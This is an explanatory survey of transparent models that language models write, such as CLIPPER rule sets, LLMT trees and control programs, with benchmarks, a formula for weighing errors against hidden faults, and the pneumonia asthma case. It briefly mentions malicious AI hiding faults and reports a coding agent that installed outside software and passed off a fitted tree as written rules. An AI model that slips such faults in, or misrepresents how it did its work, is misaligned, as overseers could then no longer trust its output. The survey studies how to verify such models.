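# Which safety-relevant tasks can be given to transparent models written by large AI models

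## What a generated transparent model is and how to weigh its errors

Large language models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. People use them to sort documents, advise on decisions and write software. They are opaque models because they compute their answers from billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell by looking at the parameters how the network will decide a given case. A transparent model consists of something like a page of rules or a short program, so a person can read and follow all of its decision logic. A generated transparent model is a transparent model that a large language model writes for a particular job. An engineer checks it and then runs it without the large model.

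Transparent models are useful for safety because somebody can read a model, test it or prove things about it before it is used to make decisions. However, a transparent model often makes more mistakes than the best opaque model on the same task and data. The difference between their error rates is called the accuracy gap.

### Four kinds of readable model

A rule set is a list of if-then conditions. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had a language model write rules that predict which customers will leave a telecommunications company. One rule applies to any customer who has fiber-optic internet and a month-to-month contract and pays by electronic check. Each rule has a weight. For a new customer, the program starts with a fixed value, adds the weight of each rule that applies, and predicts that the customer will leave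 if the total is positive.

A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next question. In a tree for sorting movie reviews, the first question might be whether the review contains "bad", "poor" or "dull". A second question, whether it contains "funny", would follow only if the review contains none of those words. Every path ends in a leaf, and the prediction there is the average outcome of the training reviews that reached that leaf.

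A generalized additive model gives each input its own contribution and adds the contributions up:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β is a constant and each f is a curve that a reader can plot. For a movie review, the inputs are phrases, and each curve is reduced to a single number. Suppose β is zero, "funny" adds 0.8 and "not good" subtracts 1.5. A review with both phrases then scores −0.7 and counts as negative. Because no phrase changes the effect of another, a reader can judge the terms one at a time. Some versions, including the widely used explainable boosting machine, also allow terms for pairs of inputs.

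A control program maps the measured state of a machine to its next action. Bosio and Mueller (2024) printed one in full in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*. Its task is to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there with a motor far too weak to lift it in one go. The program has only two rules. If the pendulum is more than half a radian (about 29 degrees) from upright, it pushes at full strength in the direction of the current motion, so that each swing gains energy. Closer to upright, it computes the push from the angle and the speed of rotation, with weights of 5 and 0.9.

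Bosio and Mueller obtained these few lines through a search in which a language model proposed programs and a simulator selected among them. They began with a program that takes random actions. In each round they gave an open language model of 15 billion parameters two of the best programs so far and asked for a better one. The simulator ran the candidates and scored them with a formula that Bosio and Mueller had shaped by trial and error. The good ones went into a database that the next round drew on. A single run produced on the order of 10,000 programs. The search also often produced programs that keep the pendulum spinning forever. After the search, the few lines control the pendulum without the language model.

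### Where the proposal came from

Language models were first used in this field to help fit ordinary transparent models. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) describes two such text classifiers, called Aug-imodels. The first is a decision tree. Its fitting procedure finds the phrase that best splits the training reviews, uses the language model GPT-3 to generate a hundred similar phrases, and discards those that make the split worse. The second is an additive model. Its fitting procedure uses a smaller language model, BERT, to turn each phrase into a list of numbers, learns one set of weights for all the lists, and multiplies each list by those weights to get a single coefficient per phrase. The finished additive model is a dictionary of phrases and their coefficients. It makes a prediction by looking up the phrases in a text and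 adding their coefficients, without using a language model.

On one collection of movie reviews, the additive model reached 81.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.0 percent for a plain phrase-counting model and 87.5 percent for a BERT model trained directly on the task. Using the language model thus closed about half the gap between the other two. Across the four classification datasets, the directly trained BERT was 4 to 6 points more accurate than the additive model. Singh and colleagues considered this a potentially reasonable tradeoff where interpretability, speed or memory is critical.

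In July 2023, the computer scientist Joar Skalse published "Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code" on the forum LessWrong, arguing on safety grounds for having the language model write the whole transparent model. He starts by observing that people can trust some solutions without trusting whoever produced them. For example, they can accept a proof that passes every check without trusting the mathematician who wrote it. But to accept a recommended chess move, they must either trust the player or be good enough at chess to judge the move themselves. Much of what people want from AI resembles the chess move.

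Skalse suggested asking the network for a readable program that picks moves. Anyone who has verified the program can then trust its moves without trusting the network or judging each move. His more practical example is medical advice. Nobody can test a chatbot on every possible input to rule out that it will ever recommend homeopathy, but one might be able to show that a readable expert system never will.

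This reasoning depends on the check, and a reader can overlook a fault in a program, including one that a compromised or badly trained model put there. The reader is then relying on trust in the author again. To avoid this, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed replacing the reader with a proof checker. AI systems would discover an algorithm and write it as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Finding such a proof requires searching an exponentially large space, but checking one is quick. The checker can also be small, and they cite one for general mathematics that takes 300 lines of Python. The AI that found the proof could be inscrutable or malicious, because a false proof fails the check. People would still decide on the specification,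 with AI assistance.

In *Constructability* (April 2024), Segerie and Gédéon proposed that language models build AI systems out of plain code, without requiring proofs. The models would work through pull requests, which are proposed changes that others review before they enter the code base. Every feature and correction would then be legible, and people could trace when and why it was added. Segerie and Gédéon judged legible code to be orders of magnitude easier to produce than proofs. They also distrusted proofs because a proof about the real world holds only if its model of the world is very detailed and very accurate.

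Segerie and Gédéon had thin evidence, which they more or less acknowledged by labeling the piece armchair reasoning. Their best example is Stockfish, a handwritten chess engine. It gained more than 700 rating points over several years while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines, which suggests that readable software can become very strong without getting much longer. But Stockfish adopted deep learning in 2020. Segerie and Gédéon also built a small prototype that recognized one class of flower using separately trained detectors for petals, leaves and stems, each a tiny neural network. It reached 76 percent accuracy, while a comparable ordinary network reached 92 percent. Their proposed follow-up project, *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, is listed on the funding site Manifund as not funded, with nothing raised. The narrower jobs do not depend on the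 larger dispute over whether general abilities can be put into readable code at all.

### Reading, editing and proving

"Inspection" covers activities that deliver different things, and a model may allow one of them without the others.

A person can read a transparent model's logic, and this is the only form of inspection that can reveal a fault nobody thought to look for. How well it works depends heavily on the model's length. The pendulum program is short enough to read easily. So are most of the controllers in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), which have fewer than ten adjustable numbers in every task except the one with a four-legged robot. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), by contrast, describes decision trees that run on features a language model has written as code, and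 a single chess model of this kind can use up to 50,000 lines of it. Each line is legible, but hardly anyone will read them all, so such a model is not much better than an opaque one for finding unexpected faults.

A person can edit a transparent model's logic. Bosio and Mueller want interpretability to include being able to change a program with a clear understanding of the consequences. Segerie and Gédéon give the example of a résumé scorer that has learned to mark down signs that an applicant is a woman. In plain code, a reviewer can find that step and delete it without retraining anything. Doctors did something similar with an asthma pattern in models of pneumonia risk. But other inputs, such as a part-time year or the name of a college, may carry some of the same information, and deleting one step leaves them in place.

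A tool can prove that a model has a particular property. The model's length matters much less here than it does for a human reader, since the machine goes through the cases, and a proof covers inputs that no test will ever try. But it covers only the property that was specified. A proof that a medical rule set never recommends homeopathy doesn't show that its dosages are right. Somebody has to think of each property and state it precisely, which is easy for "never exceed this speed" and hard for "treat applicants fairly". Reading and proving therefore complement each other, because a reader may find unexpected behavior and a prover can then establish that the repaired program no longer has it.

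All of this concerns the finished model, and here it is easy to confuse readable code with a readable fitted model. A learning program may be forty clear lines of Python which, when run on data, produce a thousand overlapping trees. A reader of the forty lines learns how the trees came about and next to nothing about what they will decide. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, keep the two apart. Their coding agents write new kinds of model as Python code, and the readability test ignores that code. It fits the model to data, prints the fitted result as text, and gives only the text to a language model along with questions about how the fitted model behaves. For example, the printed result may be

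y = 2.98·x₀ + 1.97·x₁ + 0.03·x₂ + 0.01

and the question what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are zero. (The answer is 5.97.) Other questions ask which input matters most, or which input value would produce a given output. The score is the share of questions answered correctly.

TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, was the most accurate of the 16 existing models in the comparison, but it scored 0.17 on the 157 questions that Singh and colleagues held back from the agents. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69, but its predictions were far less accurate. One of the agent-written models scored 0.71 and ranked almost level with TabPFN in accuracy. This result is encouraging for generated transparent models, but the accuracy figure is an average rank among several hundred models, so we can't tell from it how much their errors differ. The reader in these tests was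 also a language model, GPT-4o, which may be able to follow a long printout that a person could not.

A readable fitted model also doesn't show how it was made. When Kumar and colleagues asked general-purpose coding agents to work out if-then rules from examples, OpenAI's Sol went online in 10 of 24 runs to install existing learning software. In one of these runs it fitted a decision tree and copied the tree out as rules, which looked like any other rule set. This matters to someone who takes the rules as a sign of what the language model understood about the task. It is harmless if they only want to know what the rules will do because, as Skalse argues, that check concerns the program and not its author.

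### Weighing extra errors against a hidden fault

The choice between a transparent model and an opaque one depends on how many extra errors the transparent model makes and how much harm inspecting it is likely to prevent. If a system makes 100,000 decisions and the transparent model's error rate is one percentage point higher, it makes 1,000 extra errors. Suppose the opaque model may have a fault that tests miss, and that this fault would do as much harm as 3,000 ordinary errors. If inspection of the transparent model is certain to find the fault, the transparent model is the better choice whenever the probability of the fault exceeds one third, because a third of 3,000 is 1,000. If inspection finds the fault only half the time, the probability has to exceed two thirds.

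In general, inspection pays if

p × d × H > g × N

where p is the probability that the fault is present, d the chance that inspection finds it, H its harm counted in ordinary errors, g the accuracy gap and N the number of decisions. The rule assumes that both kinds of model are equally likely to pick up the fault, that it goes uncorrected in the opaque one, and that correcting it in the transparent one costs nothing.

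Since p cannot exceed one, a weak inspection may never justify using the transparent model. In the example, if readers catch fewer than one such fault in three, the transparent model is the worse choice even when the fault is certain to be there. A large accuracy gap has the same effect. The 4 to 6 points that separated the phrase dictionary of Singh and colleagues from BERT would mean 4,000 to 6,000 extra errors in 100,000, and the flower prototype's 16 points would mean 16,000. Both are more than catching a fault worth 3,000 errors could justify.

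The comparison also depends on whether the harm grows with the number of decisions, N. If a fault wrongs a fixed share of the people who pass through the system, the harm grows in proportion to N, so N drops out. The harm from a one-time disaster does not grow with N. With H fixed at 3,000 and a perfect inspection, the probability needed is one in thirty for 10,000 decisions, but no probability is high enough for a million decisions.

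Nobody can measure p directly, since by assumption the tests miss the fault. People have to estimate it from what they have found in similar systems, and honest estimates may differ by a factor of ten. The rule is still useful for showing how large the estimate would have to be.

The rule leaves out some considerations. It treats the fault as a matter of chance, but an adversary will search for it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that hostile AI systems will very likely find any weakness that a proof has not excluded. Openness can also help attackers, because a spammer who can read a filter's rules can write messages that evade them. The law may require that people who are refused a loan or a benefit receive reasons, and greater accuracy does not remove that duty. The rule also gives every ordinary error the same weight, although 1,000 extra errors spread across a population are different from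 1,000 that fall on the residents of one district.

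## Decisions about people from tabular records: the CLIPPER rule learner

Lenders, courts and hospitals often make decisions about a person from one row of a table, with columns such as age, income or past arrests. Rule sets suit this data because each condition can name a column whose meaning the reader already knows. The telecommunications rules described earlier came from CLIPPER, a program that Kumar and colleagues built to test how well a language model can write rules from examples. They also ran it on tables about income, credit, reoffending and stroke.

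### How CLIPPER writes a rule set

CLIPPER modifies SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999. SLIPPER builds each rule by searching through possible conditions and adding the ones that help most. Kumar and colleagues replaced this search with a language model and kept most of the rest of SLIPPER. The default model is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, and learning a rule set costs about four cents.

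In one run, CLIPPER learns from 250 examples in a table called Adult to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Only 60 of the 250 people earn that much, so CLIPPER starts everyone at a score of −0.57, which on its own means "no". It also gives each example a weight, which is larger where the current score is wrong. After this first step, the 60 high earners together count as much as the other 190 people.

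CLIPPER then draws 100 examples at random, favoring those with larger weights, and shows them to the language model. It prompts the model to write a single rule, as a short Python function, that picks out a cluster of high earners. In this version of CLIPPER, the model can also use a tool that reports how much of the full training set a draft rule covers. The model's first draft rule selected married people with at least a bachelor's degree. The model then added a minimum working week of 40 hours, followed by a minimum age of 30. The age condition excluded two low earners and no high earners, and the model submitted the rule with all four conditions.

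CLIPPER scores the submitted rule on all 250 examples, including those the language model has not seen. The rule covers 17 high earners, whose weights add up to p = 0.1413, and 6 other people, whose weights add up to q = 0.0158. The rule's own weight is half the natural logarithm of the ratio:

α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε))

The small number ε keeps the ratio finite when a rule makes no mistakes. It equals 1/(2n) for n examples, which is 0.002 here, so

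α = ½ ln(0.1433 / 0.0178) = 1.04

If this were the only rule, someone who met its conditions would score −0.57 + 1.04 = 0.47. The total is positive, so the model would predict a high income.

Next, CLIPPER reweights the examples. It multiplies the weights of the 17 high earners, whom the rule classifies correctly, by 0.35 (e to the power −1.04), and those of the 6 other people, whom it misclassifies, by 2.83. The two groups then have about the same total weight, so adding the same rule again would gain almost nothing. The loop repeats with a new sample, which will contain more of the people whom the existing rules misclassify or don't cover.

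CLIPPER accepts a rule only if √p − √q is larger than the gain from adjusting the starting score. In a later round of the same run, the language model proposed a rule for married executives who work at least 40 hours a week, but CLIPPER rejected it and adjusted the starting score instead.

The language model doesn't always submit the candidate rule that scores best on this measure. Before submitting its first rule, it tested one that selected people with capital gains above $7,000, which covered 12 high earners and nobody else. That rule would have scored 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the one it submitted.

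Anyone who reads the accepted rule can see that it favors married people. This may not matter in an exercise about incomes, but a lender would need to know it before using a similar rule to decide on loans. In the later round the model also tried a condition for husbands, which would have made the score depend on sex. It didn't submit that condition, but a reader could have spotted it just as easily.

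### Results on the benchmark tables

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on eight yes-or-no tasks. Six are about people as earners, students, defendants, borrowers, patients or bank clients. The other two are about the telecommunications customers and whether water is safe to drink. The team set aside a quarter of each table for testing and ran each method ten times on different random training examples. The college table is too small for the larger training sets, so most of the averages cover only the other seven tables.

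The fairest test of rule-writing gives both programs samples of 100 examples in each round. With 1,200 training examples to draw from, CLIPPER had an average error of 22.5 percent and SLIPPER 23.4 percent. CLIPPER also had a lower average error at the eight other training-set sizes, from 100 to 2,000 examples.

But SLIPPER can normally search the whole training set, and then CLIPPER stays ahead only up to about 500 examples. Showing the language model more examples at once doesn't help. On a separate group of tables, the error rose slightly when the sample grew from 100 to 400, possibly because the model gets worse at estimating totals from a long table. A list of hints giving the best single condition for each column does help. With hints, CLIPPER beat SLIPPER at eight of the nine sizes and lost only at 2,000 examples, where its error was 21.6 percent and SLIPPER's was 21.3 percent. The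 hints come from SLIPPER's own search, so the best version of CLIPPER combines the two methods.

Writing one rule at a time also lowers the error. When Kumar and colleagues asked the language model for a complete classifier at once, the error with 1,200 examples was 24.8 percent, compared with 22.4 percent for the loop with the same tools. The choice of language model mattered less. Six models, including a small open one with nine billion parameters, came within 1.5 points of each other.

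Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table below gives the error in percent with 1,200 training examples. Only CLIPPER, run here with hints, uses a language model. CORELS looks for the best very short list of rules. "Boosted stumps" adds up the outputs of 15 decision trees that each test one condition. The last column is the error from always giving the more common answer, which is what a learner gets if it finds no usable rule.

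| Task | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | CORELS | Boosted stumps | Always the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | 15.4 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 15.8 | 24.1 |
| Bank client subscribes | 10.9 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| Defendant reoffends (COMPAS) | 31.8 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 32.9 | 45.1 |
| Borrower repays (HELOC) | 29.6 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 47.8 |
| Patient has a stroke | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
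| Customer leaves | 21.2 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 20.9 | 26.5 |
| Water is safe | 38.1 | 37.5 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 39.0 |
| Average | 21.7 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 21.7 | 28.4 |

Boosted stumps match CLIPPER on average. Each stump tests one column, so their sum is a rough generalized additive model that a reader can plot. With 1,200 examples, the language model therefore does not improve accuracy over the best classical transparent model. CLIPPER is more accurate than other rule learners, and the gap is wider when examples are scarce. With 100 examples, the average error across the eight tasks was 24.5 percent for CLIPPER with hints and 25.5 percent for SLIPPER.

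The low error rates on the stroke data mean very little. About one patient in twenty had a stroke, so a program that predicts no stroke for everyone is wrong 4.9 percent of the time. No method in the comparison did better than that, and CLIPPER did slightly worse. A hospital would need to know how many of the strokes a model catches, which the error rate does not measure.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether CLIPPER relies on the language model's prior knowledge. They replaced every dataset, column, class and category name with a meaningless code (for example, "age" might become "a01") and left the numbers unchanged. With 250 training examples, the average error over the eight tasks rose from 22.7 to 23.8 percent. Error rose by 2.5 points on the reoffending task and 2.2 on income, barely changed on credit, and fell on the college and stroke tasks. So CLIPPER uses the language model's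 prior associations about who tends to reoffend or earn well, and on these tables they are mostly useful. They could also include stereotypes, which is a good reason to read the rules before using them.

CLIPPER's rule sets are usually short enough to read. The median number of rules ranges from 4.5 to 13.5 across versions of CLIPPER and training sizes. But with 2,000 examples, one version produced rule sets with as few as 1 rule and as many as 74, so anyone who needs a short rule set would have to impose a limit.

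Kumar and colleagues warn that neither benchmark accuracy nor executable rules make a model suitable for decisions about individuals. The table partly shows why, since even the best rule sets on the reoffending task are wrong about nearly one defendant in three.

### Rudin's argument that there is often no gap

Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER only with other interpretable learners, so its accuracy gap with opaque models on these tables is unknown. If CLIPPER does trail them, part of the gap may have nothing to do with readability, because error also varied among methods that all produced readable rules. With 250 examples, OpenAI's Sol averaged 20.7 percent error on the seven tasks when it could fit models with existing learning software and copy out the results as rules. Its error rose to 22.9 percent when Kumar and colleagues forbade this, and CLIPPER's was 23.5 percent on the same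 examples. But about two thirds of the rise in Sol's error came from the water data, and each figure rests on only three runs per task.

The best-known case for expecting no gap in accuracy is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate on structured data with meaningful columns. On such data, she argues, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules, once the data are properly prepared.

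Part of her reasoning is that analysts look at a model's results, find mistakes in the data, correct them and try again. She describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the records included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Understanding the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements, and the most accurate models in the end were sparse ones with meaningful inputs. If this is typical, a benchmark understates what transparent models can do, because it measures only the first attempt.

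Rudin's main example is predicting whether a person will be arrested again within two years. The algorithm CORELS, which uses no language model, produced a list of three rules from data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or
- of any age with more than three prior offenses.

For everybody else it predicts no arrest. CORELS finds such a list by minimizing

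share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS prove in under a minute that it had found the best one for the Florida data.

Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the two have similar rates of true and false alarms on the Florida data. The extra inputs also cause errors that a benchmark would miss. If people mistype 1 percent of the answers, 73 percent of 130-answer surveys will contain at least one mistake. According to Rudin, COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow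 for this themselves, but many may not know that they have to, whereas they could see such an omission in a list of three rules.

However, this comparison is weaker evidence about the accuracy gap than it appears. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin says that experts designed it without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts gained no accuracy by buying a secret formula, but not whether a powerful learning algorithm would have been more accurate. To argue that it would not, Rudin relies on other comparisons, in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well across several definitions and types of crime.

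Very short rule lists can also be less accurate. Kumar and colleagues found that CORELS was wrong about 34.8 percent of defendants, 3.0 percentage points more than CLIPPER with hints and 1.9 more than boosted stumps. They ran CORELS with default settings, which may have made it less accurate. But if the difference from CLIPPER is real, CORELS would make 3,000 more errors in 100,000 decisions. The typical CLIPPER rule set at that training size has 12 rules, which are not much harder to read than three.

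*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) gives better support for Rudin's view. The eight CLIPPER tasks come from its collection of tables. The researchers compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven other commonly used models on 20 tables. To make the comparison fair, they searched extensively for each model's best settings, which took 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data, which leaves room for a real gap on some tables. Their conclusion also concerns additive models fitted by ordinary statistical methods, and a generated rule set may be less accurate than those.

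For some tasks, the gap between simple and complicated models may be small because the records contain little information that predicts the outcome. Always answering "no" on the reoffending task gives an error of 45.1 percent, and the best method in the table reduces it to 31.8 percent. On the water task, the whole improvement is 1.5 points.

### New opaque models for tables

The strongest evidence against Rudin is recent. When she wrote, the best opaque models for tabular data were neural networks trained from scratch and collections of decision trees such as XGBoost. Since then, developers have built tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained on many tables and then applied to a new one. TabPFN is one of them.

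Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* (updated in October 2026) rated 13 models on 19 real-world tables with 435 to 48,800 rows. It used the Elo system from chess, in which a model gains points by beating others. Logistic regression, the only transparent model on the list, scored 554. XGBoost scored 527, and two similar tree-based methods scored 660 and 673. These scores fit Rudin's claim quite well, but TabPFN-3.5 scored 1,363 and the leading model, LimiX-2, scored 1,503. On the usual Elo scale, the 809-point gap between TabPFN-3.5 and logistic regression means that TabPFN-3.5 would win about 99 times in 100.

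These ratings measure how consistently one model beats another, not by how much. A model that is always 0.2 percentage points more accurate would get the same rating as one that is always ten points more accurate. The list also contains no rule sets or additive models, which can capture patterns that logistic regression misses. XGBoost unexpectedly ranked below logistic regression, which suggests that different settings might have changed the order. Still, such a consistent lead makes it hard to assume that the gap is zero.

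A court or a lender needs to know the difference in error on its own task between the best rule set it can get and the best foundation model. Published comparisons seldom report this difference. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares 16 interpretable models with one another, notes that most benchmarking studies concentrate on general-purpose algorithms. Rudin's proposed rule would produce the missing figure by requiring any organization that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

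Nobody has measured the gap yet, but the earlier rule for weighing errors can show how much it would matter. Suppose a hidden fault in an opaque bail model would wrong four in every hundred defendants, and a person reading the rule set would certainly find the same fault there. If the gap is one percentage point, the rule set is the better choice when the probability of such a fault is above one in four. If the gap is three points, the probability must be above three in four. Measuring the gap would therefore be much more useful than arguing about whether one exists in general.

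### Generated trees and rules for judging founders

CLIPPER needs at least some labeled examples to show the language model, while LLMT, the method in *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026), starts from the column names alone. LLMT is for cases where only a few labeled examples exist, and it produces a decision tree that runs without the language model.

LLMT prompts the language model for simple conditions, such as "age is at least 20", each with a confidence from 1 to 10. The prompt includes the names and types of the columns but none of the records, which helps if the records are private. An ordinary program then arranges the conditions into a tree. At each branch, it takes the conditions with the highest confidence and picks the one that best separates the labeled examples. It measures separation by Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each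 class. For example, a group of 20 borrowers of whom 10 defaulted has an impurity of 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. If a condition splits them into two groups of ten, with eight defaults in one and two in the other, the impurity of each group falls to 0.32.

In the last stage, the language model reviews each path through the tree, and LLMT changes the answer at the end of a path if the model is confident enough that it should be different. Qiu and colleagues found that this usually makes the tree more accurate, which is plausible when an answer is based on only a few examples. But it means that a tree for judging loan applicants could contradict the labeled cases. The finished tree doesn't show which answers were changed, so anyone inspecting it should ask for a list of the changes.

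Qiu and colleagues tested LLMT on 11 tables against 17 other methods, including XGBoost and TabPFN, and report consistent gains in accuracy when examples are few. They also prove a bound on how far the true error R can exceed the error R̂ on the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(2 × ((2ᵈ − 1) × ln K + ln(2/δ)) / n)

where d is the depth of the tree, K the number of conditions it can choose from and n the number of examples. Take a tree three questions deep, with 30 possible conditions and δ = 0.05. With 2,000 examples, the true error could be up to 17 points higher than the training error. With 64 examples, the margin is 93 points, which guarantees practically nothing. Qiu and colleagues admit that the bound is loose for small samples. They use it mainly to justify shallow trees, because the number of questions roughly doubles with each level.

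*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) compares generated rules with large opaque models at picking out promising company founders for venture capital investors. The data cover 4,500 anonymized founders, of whom 9 percent succeeded, meaning their company went public, was acquired or raised more than $500 million. GPT-5.2 wrote 30 rules in each of two rounds. A program kept the rules that applied to between 1 and 50 percent of founders and picked out successful founders significantly more often than chance. It then used logistic regression to give each remaining rule a weight.

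Of the founders that this model selected, 37.5 percent had succeeded, compared with 30.0 percent for GPT-4o, which judged the founders directly, and 23.0 percent for leading venture capital firms. But the rules selected fewer founders. Mahesh and colleagues also report a combined score that counts missed successes, but gives them less weight than false alarms. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on it, at 25.7 percent to the rules' 25.0. It follows from these figures that the rules found about 11 percent of the successful founders and GPT-4o about 16 percent. After the first round alone, the rules had a combined score of 27.7 percent, so the second round made the selection more precise but missed more of the successful founders.

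The comparison may make the rules look slightly better than they are, because Mahesh and colleagues seem to have chosen them using all 4,500 founders, including those they later tested the model on. One sample rule applies to founders who attended one of the world's top 50 universities and have already sold a company or taken one public. An investor who reads it can decide whether the university should count at all. GPT-4o may well also rate founders from these universities more highly, but an investor couldn't find that out by reading its code.

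## A dangerous pattern found by reading: asthma in the pneumonia risk models

The best-known case of a fault found by reading a model began in the 1990s. The fault could have led to the deaths of hospital patients, a more serious harm than the money an investor loses by overlooking a bad rule about founders. No language model wrote any of the models in this case, so it is evidence only about inspecting models.

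### Predicting who could safely go home

A project at the University of Pittsburgh aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. This required a model that predicts which patients will die. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight such models, using the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11 percent of the patients died. Each record held 46 facts from the start of the hospital stay, including age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

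To measure error in a way that fits the intended use, the researchers counted the deaths among the patients each model rated safest. For every model, fewer than 1.5 percent of the safest 30 percent had died. When they varied the share from 10 to 60 percent, the models' death rates always stayed within one percentage point of each other, with the neural network among the best. They estimated that a new study would need at least 27,000 patients, and possibly more than two million, to establish a difference between logistic regression and any of the other models.

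The neural network's reputation as the clear winner comes from different data and a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used the records of 2,287 patients to predict death, severe complications or an emergency admission to intensive care. Its best neural network had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression.

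That gap may overstate the network's advantage over logistic regression, which had scored 0.828 with 1,200 training patients and got worse when the researchers gave it all 1,601. They suspected that the way it selected its inputs caused the drop. A readable set of 35 rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network's result.

### The asthma rule

One of the eight methods in the 1997 comparison was a rule learner. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) had described how it worked on the same patients. The learner generates a large pool of rules, then selects some of them according to how much worse it is to classify as low-risk a patient who dies than to classify as high-risk a patient who survives.

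When both errors counted equally, the selected rules classified 89.9 percent of the test patients correctly, but they did so by calling almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. When the first error counted 30 times as much, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent. The rules then called only about a third of the patients low-risk, and 1 percent of those patients died, which is what the project's doctors were looking for.

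On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner also found that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana, who had worked on the original project, discusses this finding with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They say hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. Treatment there was so effective that these patients died less often than others, although without hospital care they would have been in much greater danger.

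The plan was to admit patients with a high predicted risk and send the others home with antibiotics. Asthma would have lowered a patient's predicted risk, making the hospital more likely to send them home. Patients sent home for this reason would have missed the treatment that had made asthma look safe.

Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient who is very unlikely to die in the hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. This assumption fails for patients with asthma, but they couldn't check it because their records covered only hospital patients. The ideal data would come from assigning patients to home or hospital at random, which they ruled out as unethical.

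According to Caruana and colleagues, the project team then decided against using neural networks on patients. The team could have repaired the asthma problem, for example by removing the asthma input or retraining the networks without asthma patients, but it worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could see the weight and change it.

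Parts of this account have little evidence behind them. Caruana and colleagues don't report how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how many died. They infer from the rule learner that the neural networks had also learned the pattern, but they describe no test of this. The pattern itself is better supported, because they found it again in the 14,199 records two decades later.

### Why a test on new patients could not show the fault

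Developers normally check a model on held-out data, which are records they did not use for training. The pneumonia researchers did this, and the asthma pattern passed the check because the held-out patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data.

Suppose that 5 percent of asthma patients die when they go to intensive care and that 15 percent would die at home. The model learns a risk of 5 percent, which matches the death rate in the held-out records, so the prediction looks perfect. The error appears only after the hospital starts using the model to send these patients home. More records from the same hospitals would only make the 5 percent estimate more precise. Correcting the prediction to 15 percent would even make the model look worse on the held-out records.

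The same prediction can therefore be right for one user and wrong for another. An insurer that wants to know how many of next year's pneumonia patients will die needs

P(death | patient's record, usual care)

and the model estimates exactly this. As long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients as they do now, the insurer should use the low figure. A doctor who is deciding whether to admit a patient needs

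P(death | patient's record, treatment at home)

which the hospital records don't contain. For most patients the two numbers may be close. For asthma patients they are far apart, and nothing in the model indicates which of the two it has estimated. Someone has to know how hospitals treated the patients.

Records of patients treated at home would help only partly. The 2005 study included some, since doctors had sent home 280 of its 686 test patients, but the doctors had chosen those patients, presumably because they seemed less ill. The neural network recommended home treatment for 394 patients, 132 of whom had been treated in the hospital. Nobody knows how those 132 would have fared at home, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that their outcomes would have been the same.

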